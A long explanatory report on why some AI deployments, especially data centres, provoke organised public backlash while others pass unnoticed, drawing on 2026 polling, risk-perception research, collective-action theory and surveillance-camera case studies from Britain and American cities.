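# Which AI deployments provoke mass backlash and which pass unnoticed

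## What counts as mass backlash, and how it is measured

People usually object to some uses of a new technology, sometimes in large numbers, and accept the rest. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work that once required human thought, follows this pattern. In the United States, residents have filled council meetings to oppose data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. Far more Americans encounter AI in automatic search summaries or smart speakers at home, but these have not drawn comparable crowds. Fluoride in drinking water, nuclear power stations, genetically modified food, surveillance cameras and smart electricity meters have similar histories, and researchers have argued for decades over why people protest against some uses of a technology and not others.

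In the American elections of November 2026, opponents of data centre development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). Yet Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a *Newsweek* webinar a week after the vote that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counted 47 local measures on election day. The side favouring restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of some 260,000 votes.

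These results are more compatible than they first appear. A national poll includes many people who have no project near them, and it lets them choose only one issue, so AI competes with grocery prices. A ballot measure asks the people who would live near a local project about that project alone, so they can vote no without ranking it against other issues. Lundry thinks people were voting about their bills, and that data centres were the part of the problem they could see. That may be right about their motives, but it leaves open why people in dozens of towns organised against data centres and not against other parts of the AI industry.

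### Backlash and its neighbours

Mass backlash means organised opposition to a deployment by many people outside the usual expert and activist circles, with the aim of stopping, reversing or restricting it. A deployment is the use of a technology in a particular place or on particular people, including the buildings and equipment it requires. How many people count as "many" depends on the number affected, so a few hundred residents are enough in a township but not in a country.

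*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) catalogues protests that help test the limits of this definition. Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, but only a few people were involved. Thousands of researchers and policymakers have signed open letters asking for a pause in AI development, though the signatories come largely from expert circles. Students at American graduation ceremonies, who were neither experts nor professional activists, have booed speakers who mentioned AI, but the booing was not aimed at any decision. The French school blockades of 2026 are harder to classify. Pupils, parents, teachers and unions took part, and one of their grievances was Parcoursup, the algorithmic platform that handles university admissions, but their main complaints were about underfunding, long hours and crumbling buildings.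 A clearer example of mass backlash is the New Jersey meeting in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, where a woman told officials, to cheers, to end a project, resign or face legal action.

Disapproval of AI does not count as mass backlash on its own, and neither does avoiding a product. Critics may still use and pay for AI, and people who have never used a chatbot may have no need for one. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026. About 40% expected AI to harm society over the next twenty years, 16% expected it to do good, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. Yet 49% used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew had changed the question in between. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found in March that use was rising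 as opinion worsened. This combination is most pronounced among young adults. Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, yet most of them use chatbots.

Luccioni and LaCroix would call much of this moral panic, the sociologists' term for public outrage that far exceeds the harm behind it. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's model, the media exaggerate a minor incident, and politicians and other public figures condemn the culprits, usually a marginal group, as a threat to society's values. Experts then offer diagnoses, and the authorities impose controls that outlast the scare. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that AI departs from this model because the chief warnings of catastrophe come from the heads and investors of AI companies, and the villain is an imagined, all-capable version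 of commercial software. They argue that this alarm benefits the companies because it implies that their products are powerful enough to destroy civilisation, and because it draws attention away from strained power grids, water supplies and working conditions.

The panic explanation is plausible for some of the talk about AI. It explains organised opposition less well, and the paper itself describes campaigns against data centres, strikes and copyright suits as direct reactions to material grievances. Calling a reaction a panic also requires showing that it exceeds the real harm, and there is no agreed measure of harm from AI. The definition of mass backlash does not depend on whether opponents are right. Pew Research Center found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023 and again in June 2026, so a general surge of alarm in those years cannot explain the votes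 of November 2026.

Luccioni and LaCroix point out that people use the word "AI" for chatbots, statistical methods, data centres and machines that exist only in films. A poll question about AI combines opinions on all of these. Studies of backlash should therefore examine particular deployments and treat attitudes to AI in general only as background.

### A ladder of measures

Evidence about opposition comes in five kinds, which writers easily confuse. Attitude is what people tell a pollster they think. Salience is how high they rank an issue among the problems they care about. Individual action is what a person can do alone, such as switching a product off or writing to a councillor. Organised action is a petition, protest, strike, lawsuit or campaign carried out with others, and mobilisation is the step from holding an opinion to taking part in one. The last kind is a changed decision,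 such as a council refusing a permit or an agency cancelling a contract. Opposition becomes mass backlash when it reaches organised action, whether or not it changes a decision.

AI is unpopular with Americans. The share more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023 and has hardly changed since (50% in 2025), while the share more excited than concerned fell from 18% to 9%. Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026), in *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, found that 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, compared with 54% for the price of electricity. But the results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports a survey of 8,559 people in which 44% were optimistic and 41%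 pessimistic about AI's "future development". The same slide gives 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic about AI's long-term impact on society.

Few Americans choose AI when pollsters ask them to pick the most important issue. Gallup asks Americans each month to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,200 adults in July, has no separate category for AI. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, drew less than 0.5%, compared with 28% for poor leadership in government, and did not pass 1% in any month from January to July. Results are similar when people choose from a list. In June, the polling firm Echelon Insights (2026) found that 1% of voters chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 4% placed it first or second. In a July poll published by the news site Puck (2026), the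 figures were 2% and 4%. The cost of living was the first choice of 29% in both polls. Pew Research Center (2026) asked registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss, and AI was not among the answers that reached 4%.

Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues and said its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the year. The slide gives no date or sample size, so the exact rank deserves little weight. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, criticized the whole deck as a campaign tool built on leading questions. Its complaints are fair for several of the questions but do not apply to the ranking, and Gallup, Echelon and Pew all place AI low using other methods. The claimed rise is more interesting because it suggests that AI can become more important to people without their attitudes toward it changing.

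Low salience also results partly from making respondents choose one issue over others. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported a Fox News poll in which 40% of registered voters called it extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and another 37% called it very urgent. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of midterm voters, though not the most crucial issue. Questions like these don't require trade-offs, so a voter can call many issues urgent. Even so, the exit polls suggest that Buchanan's 1% shouldn't be read as indifference, since an issue can matter to half of voters even if almost none rank it first.

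National surveys record little about individual action beyond which AI tools people use. Gottfried and colleagues found that 71% of adults expect AI to make their personal information less secure, yet in the same survey 60% read AI summaries in search results and 24% used a chatbot daily. So many people disapprove of chatbots but still use them, and refusal has become rarer.

Data centres show the opposite pattern. *American opposition to AI grows* (Alexander, 2026) cites a survey in which about three quarters of Americans oppose having one near them. Residents have campaigned against data centres and won, while AI's salience as a national issue was only 1 or 2%. Disputes therefore don't all move through the five measures in order. Where a town council makes the decision, opponents can win without national salience.

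Wilmington, Ohio, shows how the upper measures work and how they can mislead. In February 2026 the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centres. Residents gathered enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot, which counts as organised action by people outside the usual circles. About 80% of voters then chose to overturn every rezoning, which counts as a changed decision. But Lundry notes that the developer's deal had reportedly fallen apart over the summer, before anybody voted. The petition may have scared the developer off, or the financing may have failed for unrelated reasons. Counts of "defeated" projects tend to combine projects stopped by protest with projects that failed for other reasons during a protest.

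Most unpopular deployments never even lead to a petition. The blog *Artificial Debates* cites a British survey of nearly 3,000 adults in which 69% were concerned about AI and 19% were excited. It argues that people with such views don't need persuading, only a political movement to take up those views. On this view, politicians create the backlash. It is equally possible that certain deployments make a backlash easy to create, and attitude polls cannot show which explanation is right.

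### The quiet cases

Most of what researchers know about technological backlash comes from cases where it occurred, because disputes leave newspaper stories, council minutes, court files and people willing to give interviews. Deployments that nobody fought leave little more than a purchase order, so they are missing from the data. Without them for comparison, researchers can mistake a feature for a cause of backlash when it is just as common in deployments that nobody opposed.

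Case files on backlashes alone can't show whether a feature makes backlash more likely, because they don't show how common that feature is among deployments that pass quietly. Suppose a country has 1,000 deployments of some technology, 10 of which provoke a backlash, and officials consulted nobody in 9 of those 10. A reader of those ten case files might conclude that failure to consult provokes backlash. But if officials also skipped consultation in 891 of the 990 quiet cases, then 9 of the 900 unconsulted deployments provoked a backlash, as did 1 of the 100 consulted ones. Both rates are 1%, so consultation made no difference. If officials skipped consultation in only 99 of the quiet cases, the rates are 9 in 108 (about 8%) without consultation and 1 in 892 (about 0.1%) with it, and consultation looks very important.

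Real cases bring further distortions. A company that expects trouble may redesign its product or choose another town, so the deployments most likely to provoke people may never happen. Descriptions also change once a fight starts, because residents and reporters look for secrecy or high-handedness and find it, whereas no one looks for it in a quiet case. AI search summaries, for example, appeared on a page that people already used every day, without any vote or consultation. If they had caused an uproar, accounts of it would surely mention the lack of consent.

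A practical remedy is to compare pairs of deployments that are as alike as possible in technology, country and period, where people resisted one and left the other alone. A feature that both deployments had cannot be enough on its own to cause a backlash, while a feature that only the resisted one had remains a possible cause. A single pair proves little because features occur together. A data centre, for example, brings a large building, a council vote and a heavy demand for electricity, and one pair cannot show which of these mattered. Whoever picks the pairs will also be tempted to choose memorable ones. The evidence is stronger when the same feature is found only in the resisted deployment across several pairs, from different countries and technologies, though it is still much weaker than evidence from an experiment.

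Five features are the main candidates for explaining why a deployment provokes mass backlash. Personal intrusion means that a technology intrudes on an identifiable person's body, home, face, private conduct or family. A mandate is an identifiable decision that imposes a technology on people who have no practical way to refuse it. A visible site is a place that opponents can point to and that burdens its neighbours. A traceable victim is a harmed person who can link the harm to one system and one responsible body. Organised opponents are groups with the members, money and political openings to run a campaign. On a rival view, these groups matter so much that the features of the technology hardly count.

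How these features apply to frontier AI is especially important for oversight. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A general-purpose model is a single trained system that can draft a letter, write a computer program or answer a medical question, whereas older software did one job. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies build these models, and most people know them through products like ChatGPT, which 44% of American adults now use. Some prominent researchers and some heads of these companies warn that future models could escape human control. Much of the public shares this worry when pollsters raise it. In the January 2026 survey in Blue Rose Research's deck, 69% thought AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful, and 17% thought it would be mostly beneficial. ITIF dismissed the question as science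 fiction, and the question was about a hypothetical technology.

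## Why some risks alarm people more than their death tolls suggest

Cars kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power, yet nuclear power often feels more dangerous. Psychologists began to study such mismatches in the 1970s, when nuclear power was intensely controversial. Many of their findings concern features of the hazard, such as whether people choose it or have it imposed on them.

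In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used public records to plot the risk of various activities against their benefits to society. The points fell around two lines, a higher one for activities he called voluntary and a lower one for involuntary activities. He concluded that, for the same benefit, people accept roughly a thousand times more risk when they choose it themselves. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg doubts that choice was the right word for the difference. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, Sjöberg (2002) gives the example of sailing your own boat, which counts as voluntary, and taking a car ferry, which counts as involuntary because the passengers lack control, although nobody forces them aboard. Starr's records also show only what people put up with, which may be more than they would agree to. Otway and Cohen (1975), commenting on his work in *Revealed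 Preferences*, noted that the other way to learn what risks a society will accept is to ask people.

### Thirty hazards and two factors

Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, did ask. Their approach became known as the psychometric paradigm. They gave members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and their husbands a list of 30 activities and technologies, which ran from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Each person rated every item on nine seven-point scales:

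- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can prevent the harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The researchers then averaged the answers, which left a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. Many of the columns rise and fall together. Hazards that people dread, for instance, also tend to be ones they think fatal. Factor analysis exploits these correlations to replace the nine columns with a smaller number of underlying ones, called factors. With two factors, each entry in the table is approximately

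rating = (a × dread) + (b × unknown)

where the rating is measured in standard deviations from the average hazard, "dread" and "unknown" are the hazard's scores on the two factors, and a and b are the loadings, which run from −1 to 1 and give the strength of the link between that scale and each factor. The factors themselves come out of the arithmetic without names. Researchers look at which scales load heavily on each one and choose a label.

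The lasting labels are dread risk, which covers uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary hazards, and unknown risk, which covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood by science. In the 1978 data, involuntary and uncontrollable risks were grouped with the unknown factor, and they shifted to dread only in later studies.

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in August 2013. The two factors accounted for 84% of the variation in the nine scales, compared with 80% in 1978. The scale for gut-level dread loaded 0.90 on the dread factor and −0.20 on the unknown factor, while the scale for scientific ignorance loaded −0.10 and 0.85. People's ranking of the 30 items by risk had changed little in 35 years (the rank correlation was 0.83), even though the two groups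 were quite different.

In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both the dread and unknown factors. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth of 30 on the unknown factor but was still an outlier on dread. Participants gave it 5.97 out of 7 for killing many people at once and 5.28 for dread. X-rays also expose people to radiation but scored 2.01 and 2.49, so radiation alone can't explain the fear of nuclear power.

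In the replication, dread and the unknown together explained 60% of the differences in perceived risk among the 30 items. More dread went with higher perceived risk, but more of the unknown went with lower perceived risk, which conflicts with the popular version of the theory, in which people fear whatever is dreaded and unknown. Handguns, smoking and police work were near the top of the risk ranking, and people think they know those dangers well. The result is weak evidence that novelty reassures people, since participants thought science understood the risks of nearly everything on the list. The list was also drawn up in the 1970s, so it offers little test of how people respond to something truly new.

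### Average years and disastrous years

*Rating the Risks* (1979), by the same Oregon group, compared people's fears with death tolls. The group found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. Experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as the same thing. Laypeople's ratings followed them only moderately. Laypeople also disagreed with each other, even about nuclear power, the most famous case. League members and students ranked it first for risk, but members of a business and professional club ranked it eighth.

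The researchers also asked how many people would die if the coming year were a disastrous one. For nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers. Assuming 100 reactors, it put the chance of such an accident at about one in two million a year. That works out to less than 0.002 expected deaths a year, which is why the accident adds almost nothing to a technical estimate of risk even though it dominates a layperson's.

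Much, and perhaps all, of the gap over nuclear power came from this disagreement about the worst case. The explanation doesn't apply to most of the other items, because disasters mattered little for them. But it shows a limit of judging fear by death tolls. An annual count leaves out disasters that haven't happened yet, so people who worry about one may understand the statistics correctly, even if they are wrong about how likely it is.

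### Signals and outrage

Paul Slovic, one of the Oregon psychologists, extended the method in *Perception of risk* (1987), which mapped 81 hazards by 18 characteristics. He also argued that people judge an accident partly by the harm done and partly as a signal of accidents to come. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people understand trains and don't think worse of them afterwards. A small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory may cause much more alarm if people conclude that the operators do not understand or control what they are running.

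The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 is the standard example. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues, 1988) describes deaths from the released radioactivity as unlikely. Yet the accident devastated the company that owned the plant, led to stricter rules, hardened opposition to nuclear power and reduced reactor operation worldwide. Official statements can also be signals. If a regulator tells residents that a contaminant in their water is a very low risk compared with others, they may conclude officials don't care about the people who will be harmed.

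Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, turned ideas like these into advice for companies and agencies. He defines risk as hazard plus outrage, where hazard is roughly what experts measure and outrage is the public's anger and fear. *Twelve Principal Outrage Components* (Sandman, 1991) lists twelve features that make a risk feel safe or dangerous whatever its size, and they overlap heavily with the psychometric scales. A risk provokes more outrage if it is coerced, industrial rather than natural, exotic, memorable, dreaded, catastrophic, unknowable or controlled by others. The other four features concern fairness, morality, the trustworthiness of the people giving out information and the responsiveness of the process.

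The last four factors are useful because a company or council can change its conduct without changing the technology, but they are also the hardest to test. Sandman's list has no weights or method for scoring a project, and its items overlap, since people will often call a coerced risk unfair as well. People also describe a project differently once a fight has started, so some of the outrage factors a researcher finds may result from the anger they are supposed to explain.

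### How society turns a risk up or down

Questionnaire ratings leave out the influence of newspapers, campaigners and neighbours. Kasperson and colleagues tried to include it in a framework they called the social amplification of risk. The framework draws on communications theory, in which a signal passes through a series of transmitters that each strengthen or weaken it.

In the first stage, information spreads as scientists, agencies, journalists, activist groups and friends each select part of what they hear and pass it on with their own emphasis. Alarm tends to grow when there is a lot of information, when experts disagree openly, when the presentation is dramatic, and when symbols evoke older associations, as the mushroom cloud does for nuclear energy. Even reassuring coverage may add to the alarm, because it keeps people thinking about the subject. In the second stage, people respond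 to the information. They interpret it using rules of thumb and their own values, political groups take sides, and a place or product may acquire a stigma that makes people avoid it.

The response has consequences, such as lost sales or new regulation, and these become news in turn. When Switzerland recalled and burned 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacterial contamination, French makers of the same cheese were pleased at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese, including theirs, fell by more than 25%.

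Experts also influence which risks alarm people. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was intensely concerned about them, although it knew that fumes from leaded petrol were another significant source of exposure. The public therefore heard about contaminated food and water from the start, but little about the air.

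The framework also covers the opposite process, attenuation, in which a serious risk attracts little concern. The examples in 1988 were radon gas in homes, smoking, driving without a seat belt, and highly carcinogenic aflatoxins in peanut butter. Any account of quiet AI deployments needs something like attenuation, because a lack of protest may mean either that a system is harmless or that nobody has passed on the news of its harm.

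The framework is weak as an explanation. Kasperson and colleagues called it fledgling and left open whether it would ever predict particular controversies. It includes so many influences that an analyst can fit it to almost any outcome afterwards. Kasperson and colleagues also denied that there is a "true" risk which society distorts, but calling a risk amplified requires a baseline, and in practice analysts use the experts' estimate.

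### What averaging hides

Sjöberg has made the most persistent attack on the psychometric paradigm. His main complaint is that Slovic and his colleagues averaged participants' answers before analysing them, which removes most of the disagreement between people. Suppose a hazard's dread score accounts for a quarter of the variation in individual risk ratings, and personal quirks account for the rest. Averaging over 75 people divides the variance due to quirks by 75. Dread then explains about 96% of the variation in the averaged ratings, although it still explains only a quarter of the variation in individual ones.

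In a 1985 study by Slovic's group, dread and the unknown explained between 50 and 61% of the variation in laypeople's averaged risk ratings. Sjöberg puts the figure at about 20% with individual data. The two factors may explain only 15% of the variation in people's demand that somebody reduce the risk, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*. That last figure matters more here because demanding action is closer to protest than perceiving a risk is.

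He also objects that the model leaves out a major factor, the sense that a technology tampers with nature, which in some data sets accounts for the effect of dread. He further argues that dread may be a result of perceived risk rather than a cause of it. People may dread nuclear power because they think it is risky, and a correlation between the two ratings can't show which causes the other.

The best reply to the statistical complaint is *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2005), which Fischhoff co-wrote. Willis and colleagues point out that when the critics stopped averaging, they also changed the question. The original studies asked why people think nuclear power is riskier than skiing, while the critics asked why one person thinks nuclear power is riskier than another person does. To separate the two changes, Willis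 and colleagues had 30 people in Pennsylvania rate 34 environmental hazards on 17 attributes, then analysed the same answers in several ways.

| What the analysis explains | Share of variation in perceived risk explained |
|---|---|
| Differences between hazards, averaged over people | 81% |
| Differences between hazards, for each person separately | 62% |
| Differences between people, for each hazard separately | 48% |

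Averaging inflates the fit, but by less than the critics thought, and changing the question lowers it by a similar amount. *Accounting for variation in the explanatory power of the psychometric paradigm* (2007) reached the same conclusion with more traditional hazards in Santiago, Chile. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) also found that the usual factors explain individuals' judgments better than earlier work had suggested. The Pennsylvania sample was tiny and well educated, and its 48% is well above the 20 to 29% in earlier studies, so the exact numbers may not hold for other groups.

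The reply is mostly persuasive on the question of which deployments provoke a backlash, because that question compares technologies, as the original studies did. A model can predict those differences well and still fail to predict which residents will be frightened. It is less useful for predicting who will turn up to a meeting, and the reply does not address the objection about cause and effect.

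### Ratings of AI

In 1999 Sjöberg and a colleague surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about computer viruses, credit card fraud and other risks of computers and the internet. They rated the risks much higher for other people than for themselves. This surprised Sjöberg, because the two ratings are close for most technologies. A wide gap is typical of smoking and drinking, where people believe they are in control. He also thought computing was unlikely to become a stigmatised technology, partly because people saw it as irreplaceable. Both observations may help to explain why so many people now use chatbots they disapprove of.

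The closest AI equivalent of the Oregon studies is *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Philipp Brauner and colleagues. They asked 1,100 Germans to rate the likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value of 71 possible AI developments in areas such as medicine, driving, politics and war. Participants thought many of the developments likely but risky and of limited benefit. Perceived benefit influenced overall value more than perceived risk did, and perceived likelihood had no significant influence. Risk and benefit together explained about 96% of the differences in value among the developments, but these were averaged ratings, so Sjöberg's warning applies.

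The same group gave the statements to academic AI experts, who rated the developments as more likely, less risky and more useful than the public did. A smaller comparison found Chinese participants more optimistic than German ones. Neither result shows why the groups differed. Experts may know more about AI, or they may have entered the field because they liked it. Small samples from two countries also differ in many ways besides nationality.

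These studies measure how risky people think AI is, but they don't ask the questions about control, dread or delay needed to place it on Slovic's map. More recent work focuses more on differences between people. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a national Pew survey to group American adults by their opinions about AI, then compares the groups' concerns about driving safety. It assumes that people who find one technology threatening tend to be apprehensive about others. If so, some of the worry about AI comes from a general disposition towards technology. That could help explain who worries, but it cannot explain why people resist one AI deployment and ignore another.

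### From alarm to action

A catastrophe caused by frontier AI should rate high on both factors as defined. It would be involuntary, uncontrollable and deadly to many people at once. It would also be new, and few people could observe its causes. The theories therefore predict alarm, and the Blue Rose survey found it, but hardly anyone names AI as the country's biggest issue.

Even in the psychometric studies, people who see something as risky don't always want the risk reduced. Fox-Glassman and Weber asked participants how much safer each of 30 items would have to be to be acceptable. Handguns had the highest perceived risk, but the typical answer was that their current level of risk was about acceptable. In 1978, the riskier people thought something was, the more they wanted the risk reduced, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in two groups of participants. By 2013 the correlations were 0.19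 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that the link has disappeared, because the measure is noisy: participants' answers implied that skiing needed to be at least seven times safer. But it is a reason not to assume that people who consider something risky want it restricted.

Suppose people do want restrictions. They still face what economists call the collective-action problem, which Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a campaign wins a safety rule, everybody enjoys the protection, including those who stayed at home. A self-interested person will therefore join only if

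p × B > C

where B is what the rule is worth to that person, p is the chance that one more participant changes the outcome, and C is the cost of taking part.

Some invented numbers illustrate how severe this can be. If a national rule would cut a person's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one percentage point, and they value their own life at $10 million, the rule is worth $100,000 to them. But if one more campaigner has a one in ten million chance of tipping the decision, the expected gain from joining is one cent, less than the bus fare. A homeowner who expects a data centre to reduce the value of their house by $20,000 has a fifth as much at stake. But if one more voice has a one in 200 chance of swaying the township council, the expected gain from going to the meeting is $100.

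People do join national movements, although the formula, taken literally, predicts that hardly anyone would. Some join out of anger or duty, or because their friends are joining. Others care about strangers, so they see much more value in joining. Someone who gave ten million other people the same weight as themselves would value the same national rule at about $1 trillion, and the expected value of joining would rise from a cent to $100,000. This may be why catastrophic risk can attract a few very committed campaigners without attracting a crowd. Olson's own explanation was that successful groups offer members something outsiders can't have, or are small enough for each member's contribution to count.

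The political scientist James Q. Wilson applied similar reasoning to whole policies. He asked whether a policy's burdens and benefits fall on a few people, who have good reason to organise, or are spread thinly over many, who do not.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits are spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise, as employers and unions do over labour law | Entrepreneurial politics: the losers organise and the winners need a champion, as with car safety rules |
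| **Costs are spread over many** | Client politics: the winners organise and hardly anyone resists, as with a subsidy for one industry | Majoritarian politics: neither side has much reason to organise, as with state pensions |

A law restricting frontier AI would resemble car safety law. A handful of companies would bear most of the cost and have strong reason to fight it, while everyone would share the benefit, a lower chance of disaster. Wilson thought such laws usually passed only when someone took up the cause of the unorganised majority, often with the help of a scandal or a disaster. Ralph Nader did this for American car safety in the 1960s. Permission to build a data centre is closer to interest-group politics, because the developer and the landowner expect to gain and the neighbours expect to lose. The neighbours also live near one another and can complain to their local council.

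Wilson's scheme doesn't quite fit catastrophic risk. A cost spread over many people is normally small for each of them, like a few cents on the price of sugar, so they ignore it. In an AI catastrophe, each person could lose everything. The risk still doesn't work like a concentrated cost, because nobody knows whether or when the catastrophe will happen, and no group can expect to suffer it before the rest.

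## Personal intrusion: cameras, faces and children

A data centre threatens its neighbours' money and surroundings, while other deployments give people a stake by intruding on their private lives. Data collection counts as personal intrusion here only if people can picture the technology being used on them or someone close to them. Data brokers, which buy and sell consumer data, have extensive records on most Americans, but few people could name one or say what information it holds. A driver, however, can easily imagine a police officer looking up where their car was parked last Tuesday.

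People picture a technology most vividly after a campaign has described it to them, so it is safer to ask what an ordinary resident could have worked out before anyone objected. With street cameras, residents needed no campaign, because everyone knows what a camera does. Street cameras are also a good test of whether intrusion causes backlash, because people have welcomed them in some places and torn them down in others.

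### Why Britain welcomed street cameras

Closed-circuit television (CCTV) links video cameras to a recorder or a control room. British shops adopted it from the 1960s, but no more than ten British cities had street systems in 1991, according to *The Growth of CCTV* (Norris, McCahill and Wood, 2004). By 1999, 86% of local authorities had cameras in public places, according to a national survey reported in *The Diffusion, Regulation and Governance of Closed-Circuit Television in the UK* (Webster, 2004).

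The turning point came in 1993, when cameras in a shopping centre on Merseyside recorded two ten-year-old boys leading away James Bulger, a toddler whom they then killed. Television news showed the pictures night after night. The cameras had not prevented the murder, but Norris and colleagues argue that the cameras offered hope of catching the culprits. The home secretary, Michael Howard, then announced a competition for £2 million of government money for street cameras. Towns submitted 480 schemes. The government raised the sum to £5 million and funded 106 of them. Three more rounds followed, and in 1999 a Labour government set aside another £153 million for England and Wales.

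Surveys by the Home Office, independent academics and camera operators all found majority support for CCTV. Webster attributes this support to a belief, encouraged by politicians and police forces, that the cameras worked. In Chelmsford, for example, recorded crime fell by 20% after cameras were installed in the town centre, and people took such falls as evidence for CCTV, although crime can fall for many reasons. The Police Foundation's *CCTV* (2014) describes better research, a 2008 review that found a modest effect on crime, with the best results in car parks. People accepted the cameras because they expected a benefit, even though nobody had shown how large it was.

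Resistance was also limited because the government had removed the need for planning permission, and with it a chance for residents to object. Public debate rarely touched on whether the cameras needed regulating. But when Birmingham's councillors reviewed their city's CCTV in 2005, they found that most schemes had begun with demands from residents and traders.

The early cameras did intrude on particular people. Brentwood council published recognisable pictures of a man who had walked down a street with a kitchen knife, intending to kill himself, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the council had seriously interfered with his privacy. Research from the 1990s also suggested that operators were twice as likely to film black men as white men. But passers-by could not tell whom the operator was watching, so most people could keep assuming that the cameras were there to watch criminals.

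### The cameras Birmingham rejected

In 2010 residents of Birmingham forced the police to abandon a camera scheme, even though most people in the city supported CCTV. Project Champion consisted of 216 cameras, most of them in two areas with large Muslim populations. According to Birmingham City Council's *Project Champion* (2010), 170 read number plates, 46 were ordinary CCTV, and 72 of the total were covert. The report also cites surveys showing 90% support for CCTV across the city. A councillor from Sparkbrook, one of the affected districts, said that local representatives regularly backed residents who asked for cameras.

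West Midlands Police had devised the scheme in 2007, after attempted car bombings in London and an attack on Glasgow airport. Its counter-terrorism unit wanted a "net" around two districts so that it could track suspects' vehicles without following them into residential streets. The Home Office paid £3 million. At a briefing in April 2009, some attendees warned that the project might look as if it targeted Muslims. Police replied that it was more valuable for reassurance and crime prevention than for counter-terrorism.

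That was untrue of the system they were building. *Project Champion Review* (Thornton, 2010), an independent inquiry by the chief constable of another force, concluded that the project would not have delivered the crime reduction its promoters advertised. The police had never changed its design to suit the purpose they gave the public. Installation began in January 2010, and by April residents were asking why the posts were going up. Statewatch's *Policing* credits an investigation by *The Guardian* with exposing the real purpose. The civil liberties group Liberty threatened to go to court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Legal challenge to surveillance of Muslim areas* (2010) reported that the suburbs were to have three times as many plate-reading cameras as the city centre. The police halted the project after a public meeting on 4 July and took the cameras down in 2011.

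Police said none of the cameras had ever been switched on. The residents were therefore reacting to an intrusion they expected, and to having been misled about it. One community leader told Thornton's team that the affair had "set relations back a decade".

Project Champion and Birmingham's ordinary CCTV are close to an ideal matched pair, since the city, the police force and much of the equipment were the same. But Project Champion differed in at least three ways: it read number plates, it concentrated on one community, and officials hid its purpose. The plate readers alone probably didn't cause the backlash. In 2005 Britain's police chiefs called for a national plate-reading network that would store its records for two years and make 50 million readings a day by 2008. Even a 1% error rate would have put half a million wrong plates a day into the database. The Information Commissioner, Britain's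 privacy regulator, complained about the lack of debate, but the network provoked no mass street protests.

### Streetlights and faces in American cities

San Diego's "smart" streetlights also had a hidden purpose, though they did not focus on one community. In 2016 the city agreed to install thousands of them, and officials presented them as a way to save electricity and collect data on traffic and parking. The lights contained cameras, and in 2018 the police began to use the footage in investigations. Many residents learned this only in 2019. Local groups formed a coalition against the lights, and in September 2020 the mayor ordered the cameras off. A later ordinance requires the council to review the city's surveillance technologies every year.

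Facial recognition software converts a picture of a face into a set of numbers and searches a database for the closest matches, so one photograph may be enough to name a stranger. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its police and other city agencies from using it. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland followed that year, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, passed bans in 2020. These bans count as changed decisions, but they are weak evidence of mass backlash, because civil liberties groups and sympathetic councillors led most of the efforts, often before local police had made much use of the software.

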